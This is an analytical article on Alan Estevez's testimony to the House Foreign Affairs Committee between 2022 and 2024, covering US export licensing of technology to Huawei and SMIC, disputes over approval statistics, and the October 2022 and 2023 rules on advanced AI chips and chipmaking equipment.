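# Alan Estevez's defence of US chip export controls before the House Foreign Affairs Committee

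## How export licensing works and how the dispute began, to July 2022

Alan Estevez, Under Secretary of Commerce for Industry and Security under President Joe Biden, ran the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). This Commerce Department agency writes and enforces US controls on exports with both civilian and military uses, such as advanced computer chips and the machines that make them. Michael McCaul of Texas was the senior Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which oversees BIS, and later chaired the committee.

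Both men regarded China's military use of American technology as a threat, but they disagreed about whether BIS was doing enough to stop it. McCaul's main charge was that the agency kept approving sales to Chinese companies that the US government had identified as security risks, especially Huawei, the telecoms manufacturer, and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), a large contract chipmaker. Estevez maintained that such approvals were "not loopholes in our controls", as Shepardson of Reuters reported in February 2023. After BIS restricted exports of advanced artificial intelligence chips to China in October 2022, the two men argued about those chips too.

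Estevez answered the House Foreign Affairs Committee's questions in person on 19 July 2022, 28 February 2023 and 21 March 2024. He does not appear to have testified in July 2023. The committee lists no hearing on export controls between 13 July and the end of that month, and no record of an earlier July appearance has been found.

### The path of a licence application

Most American goods bound for China need no licence. Whether a shipment needs one depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. To apply for a licence, the exporter gives BIS these details and explains why approval would be consistent with the regulations.

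BIS cannot decide a licence application alone. Kevin Wolf, a trade lawyer who had been the assistant secretary responsible for export licensing under President Obama, described the process to a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee in May 2023. Staff at the departments of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy review the application (Wolf, 2023, *Reviewing the Bureau of Industry and Security, Part I*). If they disagree, an agency can escalate the case to the Operating Committee, a body of more senior career officials whose chair decides. An agency that disagrees with the chair can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where officials of roughly assistant-secretary rank cast one vote per department. The case can then go to a cabinet-level review board and finally to the President, though Wolf suspected that no case had gone that far for decades.

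Few licence applications are escalated. In the 2021 fiscal year BIS processed 41,446 applications, of which 568, or about 1.4%, reached the Operating Committee and 80 reached the Advisory Committee. Wolf, who chaired the Advisory Committee from 2010 to 2017, recalled that almost all its decisions were unanimous. He concluded that the other departments had either agreed to every licence BIS issued or chosen not to escalate it. A department that did not escalate may still have disagreed. A Defense Department official could, for example, object, lose at the Operating Committee and let the matter drop, and the escalation figures cannot show how often that happens.

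An application can be approved (sometimes with conditions), denied, or "returned without action", which means that BIS sends it back without deciding. According to the law firm Foley Hoag's *BIS Releases Statistics on Export Licenses to Huawei and SMIC*, the usual reasons for a return are probably that the exporter left out information or asked for the application back after learning that BIS opposed it. In the second case, the exporter has effectively been refused a licence, but the application does not count as a denial. An approved licence generally lasts four years, and the exporter may not ship more than its stated value.

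The reviewers apply licensing policies in the regulations, which may require denial, call for a case-by-case judgement or presume approval. Wolf therefore thought that anyone who objected to a particular licence should usually criticise the policy behind it rather than the individual decision. That is fair, but BIS is still open to criticism because it writes the regulations. McCaul made this argument in February 2023, when a House Foreign Affairs Committee press release said it was "well within" Estevez's authority to update the policies and start denying licences.

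Wolf also warned against reading much into approval rates. Applications cost money and exporters know the policies, so they seldom apply when they expect to be refused. Hardly anyone asks to sell China military or satellite equipment, so the refusals such applications would receive are missing from the statistics. An approval rate reflects both how strict the reviewers are and how well exporters predict their decisions. Wolf's rule of thumb was that a rate below 90%, with returned applications rising, means that officials are applying a stricter policy than the published one.

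### Huawei, SMIC and the Entity List

The Entity List is BIS's list of foreign organisations to which specified exports need a licence. BIS created it in 1997 to deal with nuclear and missile proliferation and has since used it for much wider purposes, including human rights. Listing a company such as Huawei extends the licence requirement to ordinary products that an American firm could otherwise ship to China freely, but does not in itself ban exports to the company.

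BIS listed Huawei in May 2019, citing national security, and SMIC in December 2020, because it feared SMIC would divert advanced technology to military users. Some law-firm notes wrongly date SMIC's listing to 2019. Accounts differ on how BIS judged licence applications. According to the law firm Barnes Richardson, the published entries set a "presumption of denial" for most Huawei and SMIC applications. But BIS said in 2023, in comments carried by VnExpress, that it reviewed licences for some well-known Chinese companies under Trump-era policies with no such presumption.

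The two accounts are compatible if the exceptions were broad, and one description of the policy suggests they were. In a Reuters report published by the Deccan Herald, an unnamed former senior Commerce official from the Trump administration said the goal was to keep leading-edge technology from the two companies without needlessly harming other US exports. Still, someone who read only the published entries would have expected most applications to be refused, and much of the later dispute comes from the gap between that expectation and actual licensing decisions.

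### The figures released in October 2021

Outsiders could not easily see how the policy worked in practice because federal law keeps licensing information confidential. A congressional committee may obtain it but may publish it only if it determines that disclosure is in the national interest. Commerce gave the committee a batch of records on listed companies on 18 May 2021. On 21 October McCaul asked for unanimous consent to publish totals drawn from them, and the Democratic chairman, Gregory Meeks of New York, agreed. The transcript, in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Markup of Various Measures* (2022), also shows that the release excluded applicants' names, brand names, item descriptions, classification numbers and licence numbers. The public could learn how much BIS had approved, and in what broad categories, but could not judge whether any particular sale was dangerous.

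The figures cover 9 November 2020 to 20 April 2021. Foley Hoag set out the full count:

| | Huawei | SMIC |
|---|---|---|
| Applications received | 169 | 206 |
| Approved | 113 ($61.4 billion) | 188 ($41.9 billion) |
| Returned without action | 48 ($29.8 billion) | 17 ($1.2 billion) |
| Denied | 2 ($57 million) | 1 ($57 million) |

This count gives no outcome for six Huawei applications, which were presumably still pending. The two denial totals match to within two dollars, so the same application may be counted under both companies. If approvals overlap in the same way, adding the two companies' totals overstates the combined value.

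Senator Marco Rubio, a Florida Republican, wanted President Biden to explain why the companies were still receiving "waivers". Wolf later objected to that word, arguing that a licence waives nothing because it is a finding that an export fits US policy. The Commerce Department called the release an "arbitrary snapshot" that risked politicising the process. According to a report carried by the Deccan Herald, it added that exporters use only about half of all licences and that the Biden administration was following policies it had inherited. The policies did predate Biden, as Reuters had found $87 billion of approvals for Huawei's suppliers under President Trump after the 2019 listing.

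Eighty of the 113 Huawei approvals, and 121 of the 188 for SMIC, covered non-sensitive goods that needed a licence only because the buyer was on the Entity List. That supports the department's case for about two-thirds of the approvals, but leaves 100 licences outside that class. "Non-sensitive" is also a looser term than it sounds, since BIS itself noted that nearly half of the items in the low-control categories were semiconductors. BIS added that in many cases Huawei or SMIC was not the end user. Without item descriptions, nobody outside government could assess the licences much further.

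BIS approved roughly two-thirds of the Huawei applications and returned more than a quarter. Those figures point to unusually strict reviewing by Wolf's 90% rule but look lenient against a published presumption of denial, so both sides could cite them in support.

### The hearing of 19 July 2022

Estevez first appeared before the committee nine months later, on 19 July 2022, about three months into the job. He was the only witness. The Commerce Department's file of his written statement (Estevez, 2022) and the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2022) both give that date. *House Foreign Affairs Committee Talks China Export Controls, CHIPS Act*, from the Coalition for Prosperous America, a trade group, wrongly gives 10 July.

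The official subject was the economic response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In opening remarks reproduced on the video site Rumble, Meeks praised BIS for working with 37 other countries to restrict technology exports to Russia. Estevez said worldwide semiconductor exports to Russia had fallen by around 75%.

Citing the Congressional Research Service, McCaul told Estevez that the United States had exported more than $125 billion of goods to China in 2020 and that BIS had required licences for only 2% of them. He added that 99% of "controlled technologies" had gone to China without a licence. The 2% figure does not support that claim, because it is a share of all exports and does not measure how much sensitive technology escaped review. It does show that the four-department process, however careful, applied to a very small part of the trade, but that was a criticism of the rules more than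 of the officials who ruled on applications.

McCaul's other statistic, from the October 2021 release, was that BIS had denied less than 1% of applications for Huawei and SMIC while approving $100 billion worth. The percentage is right, since BIS denied three of 375 applications, but McCaul left out the 65 that it returned without action. With those included, about 18% of all the applications ended without a licence, as did close to 30% of those for Huawei. The decisions also predated Estevez's tenure, and some predated the Biden administration. McCaul acknowledged that the period spanned two administrations but complained that "business as usual" had continued.

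Neither the Coalition for a Prosperous America nor the law firm Mayer Brown, both of which wrote up the session, reports a direct reply from Estevez on the Huawei and SMIC approvals. McCaul asked whether BIS should list YMTC, a state-owned Chinese chipmaker that was about to supply Apple. According to the Coalition, Estevez answered that he wanted every listing to be solid enough to survive a lawsuit: "I want it to stick." That is a reason to add companies slowly, but it has no bearing on how freely BIS should license sales to companies already listed.

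Claudia Tenney, a New York Republican, asked why more than half of the companies on the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies were missing from the BIS list. Estevez said that he asked the same question, that the lists followed different rules, and that he was talking to the Defense Department about harmonising them.

Estevez was less convincing on China's help to Russia. He told Susan Wild, a Pennsylvania Democrat, that BIS had seen no "concerted effort" by China to replace the goods Russia had lost, and that Chinese companies were not helping Russia. McCaul had already cited a *Wall Street Journal* report of Chinese firms selling Russia goods that the Russian military needed, and had pointed out that BIS itself had put Chinese companies on the Entity List for supporting that military. He objected that BIS had stopped there, without imposing sanctions or using the foreign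 direct product rule, which extends US controls to some goods made abroad with American technology.

Estevez said that BIS was "closely reviewing" its approach to China and that he would do everything in his power to keep sensitive technology from Chinese military contractors. He wanted a new export-control arrangement among allies, aimed at China as well as Russia, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Conducting Outreach on New Export Control Regime Focused on China* (2022). Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, raised the reason for working with allies when he observed that China could often buy from another country what the United States refused to sell. Estevez replied that the other advanced producers were going along with Washington. When Tenney urged the United States to act alone, Estevez said that he disliked doing so but kept it as an option.

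Several Republicans also pressed for limits on chipmaking equipment. Estevez said that BIS was "looking at" them, and that he was "pretty confident" the most advanced American microelectronics were already "stopped". Less than three months later, BIS imposed the October 2022 rules on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment without waiting for the allies.

McCaul also complained that BIS had sent none of the quarterly updates the committee had requested after the first batch of licensing records, "perhaps because it was quite revealing". In February 2023, when Estevez returned to the committee, McCaul made public his next total, $23 billion in approvals for listed Chinese companies.

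## The February 2023 hearing: McCaul's attack on licences for Huawei and other listed companies

When Estevez returned to the committee on 28 February 2023, Republicans controlled the House and McCaul chaired the committee. In January McCaul (2023) had threatened to use compulsory powers if the Commerce Department did not answer the committee's old requests. In one of them, from November 2020, the committee had asked for licensing data on every Chinese company on the Entity List, but the first batch of data covered only Huawei and SMIC. BIS then gave McCaul data on all the listed Chinese companies, but only for decisions it made between January and March 2022.

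Estevez was one of four witnesses, and members spent much of the session on foreign aid, fentanyl and a Chinese surveillance balloon that had recently crossed the United States. McCaul asked only one question about the licensing figures, near the end of his five minutes, and Estevez's answer took up the remaining time.

### McCaul's charge

McCaul said that in those three months BIS had denied 8% of applications to supply listed Chinese companies and approved more than $23 billion worth. He asked how that fitted Estevez's assurance that BIS was doing everything in its power to keep sensitive technology from China's military (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Combating the Generational Challenge of CCP Aggression*, 2023). He had already accused BIS of approving such sales "mindlessly". He also said of the Chinese, "They steal it. We do not have to sell it to them." He cited a Chinese hypersonic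 missile that he said only American technology had made possible, and reports of Western-made parts in the balloon, but he did not trace either to a licence BIS had granted.

The committee agreed at the hearing to publish totals from the new data, and McCaul released the number of licences that Friday. Reuters (2023) reported that BIS had approved 192 of 242 applications, denied 19 and returned 31 without action. Of the approved licences, 115 included controlled technology, meaning goods that BIS names individually on its control list. Ordinary goods not on that list fall into a catch-all class called EAR99.

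Some press accounts misstated the period covered by the $23 billion. The Washington Times (2023) wrote that it was six months, although it gave the right dates further down, while VOA correctly referred to the first quarter of 2022. McCaul had contributed to the confusion by also saying that in "one recent 6-month time period" BIS had approved $60 billion for Huawei and $40 billion for SMIC. Those totals had been released in October 2021, and the decisions behind them were about two years old by the time of the hearing.

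Neither set of figures covered anything BIS did after it imposed the October 2022 rules. Estevez had taken over the agency only in the spring of 2022, so he had made few if any of the decisions that McCaul was criticising, though he had kept the policy behind them.

### Estevez's answers

Estevez replied that the Entity List "is not a blanket embargo". He was right about the law, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not break its own rules merely by granting licences. Each listing carries its own licensing policy, but people disagree about how lenient those policies are. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former assistant secretary at Commerce, told a House subcommittee in May 2023 that 81% of roughly 473 listed Chinese companies had some form of case-by-case review. In her view this came close to taking them off the list, according to the Coalition for Prosperous America's *Biden's China Bans*.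 But BIS's *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls* (2024) gives a presumption of denial as the policy for most listed parties. Both could be right if many entries presume denial in general but make exceptions for particular items. If so, how lenient the policies are in practice depends on how much trade goes through the exceptions.

He also said that the departments of Defense, State and Energy reviewed licences alongside BIS. Later he told Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, that only 1.1% of discussions over licences or listings went up to assistant secretaries, because the departments usually agreed. Such a low rate makes it less likely that BIS was regularly overriding the Pentagon, but it does not answer McCaul's complaint, since four departments can all agree on a loose policy.

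Estevez said that the Trump administration's licensing rule for Huawei still stood and that it "allows things below 5G, below cloud level to go". BIS would therefore license sales to Huawei of technology less advanced than that used in fifth-generation mobile networks or cloud computing. Eleven months earlier, the Congressional Research Service (2022) had described a looser policy, naming cloud technology among the areas in which a lack of restrictions let Huawei buy American goods. BIS may have tightened the policy in between, or Estevez may have simplified a complicated policy.

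The policy began under Trump, but the Biden administration had by then kept it for two years. BIS had shown with the October 2022 rules that it could impose sweeping new controls quickly. Estevez noted that SMIC now came under those rules too.

Estevez ended by saying "all those things are under assessment". This was his most significant answer, because it left open the possibility that the Huawei policy was too permissive, but he gave no date for a decision. He had told the committee in July 2022 that BIS was reviewing its approach to China, and seven months later he described a "top to bottom review" that was still going on.

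### Questions from other members

Amata Coleman Radewagen, the Republican delegate from American Samoa, asked why BIS let American technology go to SMIC at all. Estevez said the listing was "not a complete stop". BIS withheld the most advanced equipment, he said, so SMIC could not make chips below 14 nanometres (smaller numbers mean more advanced chips). He called older chips a "ubiquitous commodity". The 14-nanometre limit was the aim of the controls, and Estevez offered no evidence about what SMIC could actually make.

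Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, asked how many of the approved China licences were for companies on the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies or a similar Treasury list. That number would have been a better test of McCaul's charge than any approval rate. Estevez did not have the number but promised to supply it.

Young Kim, a California Republican, returned to the mismatch between the Pentagon's list and the Entity List, which Estevez had said in 2022 that he was working to fix. Her example was CRRC, which she described as a well-known supplier to the Chinese military and which was on the Pentagon's list but not the Entity List. Estevez replied that the Pentagon's list had no consequences for the companies on it, whereas BIS needed specific facts before it could list a company. He also wanted to see that the company was buying American goods, since otherwise listing it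 would achieve little.

Kim answered that lawyers consulted by the committee saw minimal legal risk. Congress had exempted BIS from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging an agency's decision in court, and BIS had won the only two recent lawsuits that the committee could find. Estevez said that he was not a lawyer, that his own lawyers often told him why he could not list a company, and that he had "zero political concern". He did not identify an error in Kim's reading of the law. He had earlier argued for caution because he wanted listings to survive a lawsuit, but that argument is weaker if BIS had been winning.

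Kim also said that BIS had listed 114 Chinese parties in 2019, 147 in 2020, 85 in 2021 and 68 in 2022. Estevez did not accept that the rate was falling, but his own total of 160 since President Biden took office is close to Kim's count of 153 for 2021 and 2022, and far below her 261 for 2019 and 2020.

Mast suspected the State Department of holding back listings that the four departments had already approved. Estevez said he knew of none and declined an invitation to check with his staff.

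Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, said that Chinese buyers escaped the controls by setting up dummy companies in other countries. Estevez conceded that there was "a bit of whack-a-mole". Pressed by Darrell Issa, a California Republican, he agreed that BIS sometimes punished exporters only after they had shipped the technology, though he said that it stopped some shipments in advance. He told Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, that BIS could check how recipients in China used American goods but could not do the same for goods that China exported to other countries.

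### What the approval rates measure

The figures in Estevez's written testimony seem much stricter than McCaul's 8%. Shepardson reported that the government approved 69.9% of applications involving China in fiscal year 2022 (October 2021 to September 2022) and denied or returned 30.1%. The China applications took 77 days on average, compared with 40 for all applications. But in May 2023 Steve Coonen, a former Defense Department adviser on technology exports, told the House subcommittee that BIS had approved 91% of applications to send China controlled technology with military uses in 2022.

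Most of the gap comes from how people count the applications that BIS returns without action. Suppose exporters file 100 applications, and BIS approves 70, denies 7 and returns 23. The approval rate is 70% if the returns are counted and 91% (70 out of 77) if they are left out. A critic can accurately cite the 7% that BIS denied, while BIS can cite the 30% that ended without a licence.

The real figures behave in much the same way:

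| Applications | Approved, counting returns | Approved, leaving out returns | Denied or returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed Chinese companies, January to March 2022 | 79% | 91% | 21% |
| All China, fiscal 2022 | 69.9% | no figure | 30.1% |
| All China, calendar 2022 | about 74% | 91% | about 26% |

The first row comes from the counts Reuters reported. The last row combines Coonen's 91% with testimony from Thea Rozman Kendler, an assistant secretary at Commerce, that the government had denied or returned about 26% of 5,064 applications in 2022 (Shepardson, 2023). The two officials' figures are compatible if Coonen left out returns and both were counting roughly the same applications. In that case, BIS would have returned nearly a fifth of the applications. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that including returns had an effect of similar size,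 lowering China's approval rate by 20 percentage points. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Approves Nearly All Tech Exports to China, Data Shows* (2022) also left returns out of its approval rates, which were 94% for 2020 and 88% for 2021.

Treating every return as a refusal would be just as misleading. Some returns are refusals in effect, but the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *BIS Licensing Data Report Breakdown for PRC Companies on the Entity List* (2023) also lists reasons for return that mean the exporter needs no BIS licence, because an exception applies or the goods fall outside Commerce's authority. The real refusal rate for listed companies in early 2022 therefore lay between 8% and 21%.

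Comparing the rows is more awkward for Estevez. BIS approved a larger share of applications for listed companies than for China as a whole, even though the government had singled out the listed companies as risks. This is partly because applications for listed companies are more often for harmless goods. Exporters to an ordinary Chinese buyer usually need a licence only for sensitive goods, but exporters to a listed company may need one even for office furniture.

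The committee's chart allows a rough correction for this, because it puts 15 of the 19 denials in the controlled category. Leaving out returns, BIS approved 115 of 130 applications for listed companies that included controlled technology, or 88%, slightly below Coonen's 91% for China in general. The numbers are small and "controlled" covers goods of very different sensitivity, but the figures provide little evidence that being on the Entity List made approval much harder.

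The 77-day average shows that China applications took longer, but not that officials decided them more strictly. CSET also compared BIS with the State Department office that licenses arms exports. That office approved 81% of applications in fiscal 2021 and denied only 0.7%, so high approval rates are not unique to BIS. However, the comparison reveals little about how BIS handles China applications, because the United States does not sell arms to China.

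### Whether the approvals were dangerous

Meeks, now the senior Democrat, did not oppose releasing the data, but he called it "disingenuous" to infer from the totals that BIS was approving harmful sales. He said BIS publishes its policies, so companies generally do not apply when they know it would refuse. He added that licensing let the government see what companies were exporting.

Meeks's point, which Wolf also made, means that a low denial rate is weak evidence of leniency and that Estevez's 30.1% is equally weak evidence of strictness. The licences BIS approved, and for whom, are more useful evidence.

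At Meeks's request, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a statement on the data, *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023). BIS explained that exporters estimate how much they will want to ship over a licence's four years, and that they do not fully use a substantial number of licences. A sale also needs a licence when the listed company is only an intermediary, so some of the goods were going to someone else. These are good reasons not to read $23 billion as the value of goods delivered to listed companies, but BIS gave no figures for either effect. If exporters shipped only half the licensed value, they would still have shipped more than $11 billion of goods.

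BIS also said that the licences "primarily" involved low-technology EAR99 goods and other items that posed no significant security concern for the intended use. Three-fifths of the approved licences included controlled technology, so the strength of this defence depends largely on what those "other items" were. BIS may have been counting individual items or dollars rather than licences, since a single licence can cover both EAR99 goods and controlled technology, but its statement gave no breakdown.

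McCaul replied, according to VnExpress, that the approvals were unacceptable because the technology was going to the Communist Party's surveillance and military efforts. Part of his argument holds despite BIS's objections. Unused licences and intermediaries reduce the total, but probably not to zero, and BIS had approved all of it. However, the totals do not show that any of the goods went into weapons or surveillance systems. McCaul, who had seen more of the underlying data than the public had, named no dangerous sale, though the confidentiality law may have stopped him.

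According to figures BIS published in 2024, the government approved $222 billion of applications involving listed Chinese parties in 2021, or about $55 billion a quarter. The $23 billion total for early 2022 was less than half that. From 2018 to 2023 the government approved 2,641 of 3,934 applications, or 67%, but only about 38% by value, because the applications that failed were much larger on average.

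The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said these totals were large partly because of the foreign direct product rule, which it had applied to Huawei in August 2020. For example, an American company might need a licence to sell test equipment to a foreign customer if it knew the customer would use it to make products for Huawei, even though Huawei would never receive the equipment. The totals therefore reflect how widely BIS required licences as well as how much it approved.

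### The letter of 6 March 2023

McCaul responded with a letter six days after Estevez said that the Huawei policy was "under assessment". Press reports at the end of January had said that the administration had stopped granting licences for Huawei, which seemed to contradict Estevez's testimony that the old rule still applied. In the letter, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023) published, McCaul noted that nothing in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules, had resolved the discrepancy.

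McCaul asked whether BIS had halted new Huawei licences and, if so, when. He also asked whether it would revoke existing licences and, if not, how many would remain in force, how long they lasted, what they were worth and whether BIS would renew them. He asked when BIS would finish assessing the policy, if it was still doing so. He set a deadline of 16 March.

In the letter, McCaul complained that BIS appeared to deny "few if any" Huawei licences, even for controlled items. The 2020–21 figures support him on formal denials, as BIS denied two Huawei applications and approved 113, but it also returned 48. He cited an August 2021 Reuters report that BIS had licensed sales to Huawei of chips for video screens and sensors in vehicles. If those chips fell below the 5G threshold, BIS was following the policy Estevez had described, and McCaul was objecting to the policy itself.

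BIS does not appear to have published a reply. The closest it came was in July 2024, when it released its summary of licensing for listed Chinese companies in response to a committee request. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), the committee's Republican leadership also received data that BIS did not make public, so McCaul may have learned more than the summary contains.

According to the summary, officials were still reviewing Huawei applications case by case under the policy set in 2019 and 2020. Sixteen months after the hearing, the assessment had apparently not led BIS to replace that policy. BIS gave exercise equipment, office furniture and touchscreen sensors for tablets as examples of what it had approved for Huawei, and said the sensors were widely available from Chinese and other foreign suppliers. Because BIS chose the examples, they cannot show how typical such sales were.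 BIS disclosed that it had revoked eight Huawei licences since the start of 2024, but not how many remained in force, what they were worth or whether it would renew them.

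## The AI-chip rules: Estevez's case for them and the pressure to tighten them, October 2022 to October 2023

McCaul attacked the licences for Huawei but not the controls on AI chips. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee transcript of the February 2023 hearing, he said he had commended the Biden administration for its October 2022 rules, although he thought its wider efforts fell short. Those rules were stricter than the licensing he complained of, because BIS would by default refuse a licence to send advanced AI chips to any buyer in China.

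### What the October 2022 rules controlled

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) contains the text of the rules. BIS put them into force that October without first seeking public comment, because it considered the matter urgent, and invited comments afterwards.

An AI chip needed a licence if it both had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The processing score is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. Connection speed matters because developers train large AI models on many chips that must constantly pass results to one another. Computers containing such chips needed a licence too.

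BIS applied the foreign direct product rule to these chips, so the controls reached many chips made outside the United States. Three weeks after the rules came out, Estevez explained at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, that a Chinese company could no longer have TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, make its most advanced designs and ship them back to China (CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022)).

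Exporters also needed licences for parts going into Chinese supercomputers, which BIS defined as machines capable of at least 100 quadrillion high-precision calculations per second within a set volume. BIS tightened the rules for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. It linked some of them to supercomputers that it believed were used in nuclear weapons work.

The chipmaking controls covered certain advanced tools, and almost anything else under US jurisdiction that an exporter knew was going to a Chinese factory making advanced chips. For logic chips, which do the computing, "advanced" meant 14 nanometres or below. BIS set separate limits for memory chips. It would consider licence applications case by case if the factory in China was owned by a company from the US or an allied country.

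Finally, Americans needed a licence to help such factories make advanced chips, for instance by servicing a machine, even one outside US jurisdiction. Estevez said at CNAS that he wanted to reach the people making decisions and working on production lines, not "the billing clerk".

### Estevez's case for the rules

Estevez told the committee in February 2023 that many powerful chips found in consumer goods could also run mass surveillance in Xinjiang or help model nuclear missiles and other weapons. BIS listed other military uses in the rule, including electronic warfare, logistics and faster battlefield decisions.

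To keep China's military from using the chips in these ways, BIS restricted sales to every Chinese buyer. It justified this by citing "military-civil fusion", the Chinese government's strategy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. An American exporter could not easily tell where a chip would end up, so BIS required a licence regardless of the buyer's intentions. This argument is strongest for chips that a buyer could easily pass on or rent out to the military, and weaker where an exporter could check how the chips are used.

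One member of the public objected that Chinese weapons rely mainly on older chips made in China. BIS accepted that this might be true of some weapons, but replied that advanced chips were critical for hypersonic missiles and for the supercomputers that help design weapons (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023)). That is a good reason to control supercomputers, but a weaker one for refusing chips to an ordinary Chinese software company.

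Estevez also told the committee, "We are not engaged in economic warfare as the PRC government often claims." At CNAS he had pointed out that the rules left China free to make older chips (28 nanometres and above) for products such as washing machines. He said nobody had ever asked him to balance security against trade, and that he did not coordinate with the Commerce Department's trade officials when he started work on a control.

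An analyst from the Carnegie Endowment asked Estevez whether the rules might harm China's economy more than its military. He answered that economic effects could be a consideration, but that national security would override them. His denial that the rules were economic warfare was therefore about their purpose, and it could be true even if they did great economic damage.

The administration's wider policy makes the distinction harder to maintain. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said staying a couple of generations ahead of China in key technologies was no longer enough, and the United States should keep as large a lead as possible. BIS later said the October 2022 rules were consistent with this policy. Because civilian and military AI use the same chips, the United States could hardly pursue that lead without holding back Chinese companies that had no military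 customers.

Third, Estevez argued that controls work best when allies adopt them too, as they had against Russia. He called acting alone in October 2022 a "down payment" to show allies that Washington had "skin in the game". He said that no foreign company yet made equivalents of the roughly 11 American tools on the new list, but that ASML of the Netherlands or Tokyo Electron of Japan could develop them over time. He expected to reach an agreement with allies before then.

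In February 2023 Estevez declined to discuss the negotiations in public. Japan introduced its own controls on chipmaking equipment in July 2023 and the Netherlands did so in September, so he was largely right about the allies. But by then American toolmakers had worked under the stricter rules for most of a year.

### How the A800 escaped the 2022 rule

Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, could no longer freely sell its A100 to China. In November 2022 it announced the A800, a version for the Chinese market with a slower connection to other chips. Nvidia's data sheets list the same processing speed for both chips, 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives each a score of 4,992 (312 × 16).

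| | A100 | A800 |
|---|---|---|
| Processing score | 4,992 | 4,992 |
| Connection speed (gigabytes per second) | 600 | 400 |
| October 2022 rule: score of 4,800 and connection of 600 | Controlled | Not controlled |
| October 2023 rule: score of 4,800 is enough | Controlled | Controlled |

The A800 was above the processing threshold but below the connection threshold, so Nvidia could sell it to most Chinese buyers without a licence. It was as fast as the A100 on work that fit on one chip. It was slower only when chips had to exchange a lot of data, and developers could reduce the delay by changing how they divided the work among chips.

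The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the connection test in October 2023, as it announced in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*. The A800 now needed a licence because of its processing score alone. BIS wrote in one reply to public comments that it was keeping the test, but this appears to be a drafting error, because the new thresholds do not include it.

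Without a further test, chip designers could have got round the new rule by dividing a powerful chip into smaller ones. A chip with a score of 2,400 and an area of 400 square millimetres, for example, would fall well below 4,800, but a buyer could use two of them to reach that total.

BIS therefore added a test of "performance density", which is the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a score of at least 1,600 now needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. The hypothetical chip has a density of 6 (2,400 ÷ 400), so it would need one. Its designer could halve the density to 3 by spreading the same circuits over 800 square millimetres, but larger chips cost more to make. If the larger chip was designed for data centres, it would also fall into a new lower band. Exporters of chips in that band to China had to notify the government and wait up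 to 25 days to learn whether they needed a licence.

### Lawmakers and chipmakers in the summer of 2023

BIS had planned to issue the final rules in March 2023, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Includes Plans to Finalize New China Chip Controls* (2023). In June it was still drafting them and had not sent its changes to other agencies for review. One official said BIS might address Chinese workarounds and was discussing what to do about Chinese data centres that rented out access to chips they already owned (Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Working 'Day-In and Day-Out' on Finalizing China Chip Controls, Official Says*).

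On 18 July, as the heads of several American chip companies prepared to lobby in Washington against tighter controls, McCaul issued a statement supporting the October 2022 rules. But he called it "vital" to update them so that China could not use the latest AI technology for military purposes or human rights abuses. "The White House must put national security ahead of commercial interests," he said (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Statement Ahead of Chip CEOs Efforts to Stop U.S. Export Controls* (2023)). He did not say which thresholds BIS should change.

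Estevez said at CNAS that chip companies wanted clarity and equal treatment with foreign competitors, that he intended to give them both, and that their feedback was "actually pretty good". Nine months later, their trade association, the Semiconductor Industry Association, warned that repeated restrictions that were "overly broad, ambiguous, and at times unilateral" could make American companies less competitive, disrupt supply chains and provoke Chinese retaliation, the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter reported.

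The industry also argued on security grounds that American chip companies spend part of their Chinese revenue on research, so losing those sales could shrink the technological lead that the controls are meant to protect. Congress had shared this concern when it told the government, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, to avoid harming American leadership in science and technology. Companies and others who commented on the rules added that foreign manufacturers might drop American technology to escape US jurisdiction, and that Chinese suppliers were already gaining business.

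BIS conceded that foreign manufacturers faced a heavier compliance burden and that Chinese suppliers might fill gaps in the market. It said it had aimed the controls at goods China needed but could not make itself. This is a reasonable answer for the best AI chips, which Chinese buyers could not easily replace in 2023, but not for products they could buy elsewhere. Estevez had agreed at CNAS that stopping American sales of something "ubiquitous in the world" would achieve nothing. Even controls on the best chips immediately reduce American companies' sales, while the security benefit depends on how long Chinese companies take to catch up.

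On 20 July the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, a separate body from McCaul's, questioned officials from three departments, including Thea Kendler, an assistant secretary of commerce who worked under Estevez. According to a summary by SIFMA, a financial-industry trade group, she said the advanced computing rule had been extremely effective in limiting China's military use of AI and supercomputers (*The Biden Administration's PRC Strategy* (2023)).

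Mike Gallagher, the Wisconsin Republican who chaired the Select Committee, wanted BIS to seek a vote on denying Huawei all American technology. Kendler replied that BIS already denied Huawei all advanced technology, and that controlling a technology across the whole of China was perhaps more effective than listing one company. Ely Ratner of the Defense Department said the administration was still waiting for information on what broader Huawei controls would cost (Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Call for More China, Huawei Controls*). Kendler's case for whole-country controls is persuasive, because a listed company can get technology through an unlisted one. But such controls work only if their thresholds are well chosen, and Nvidia had already designed a chip to fit under one of them.

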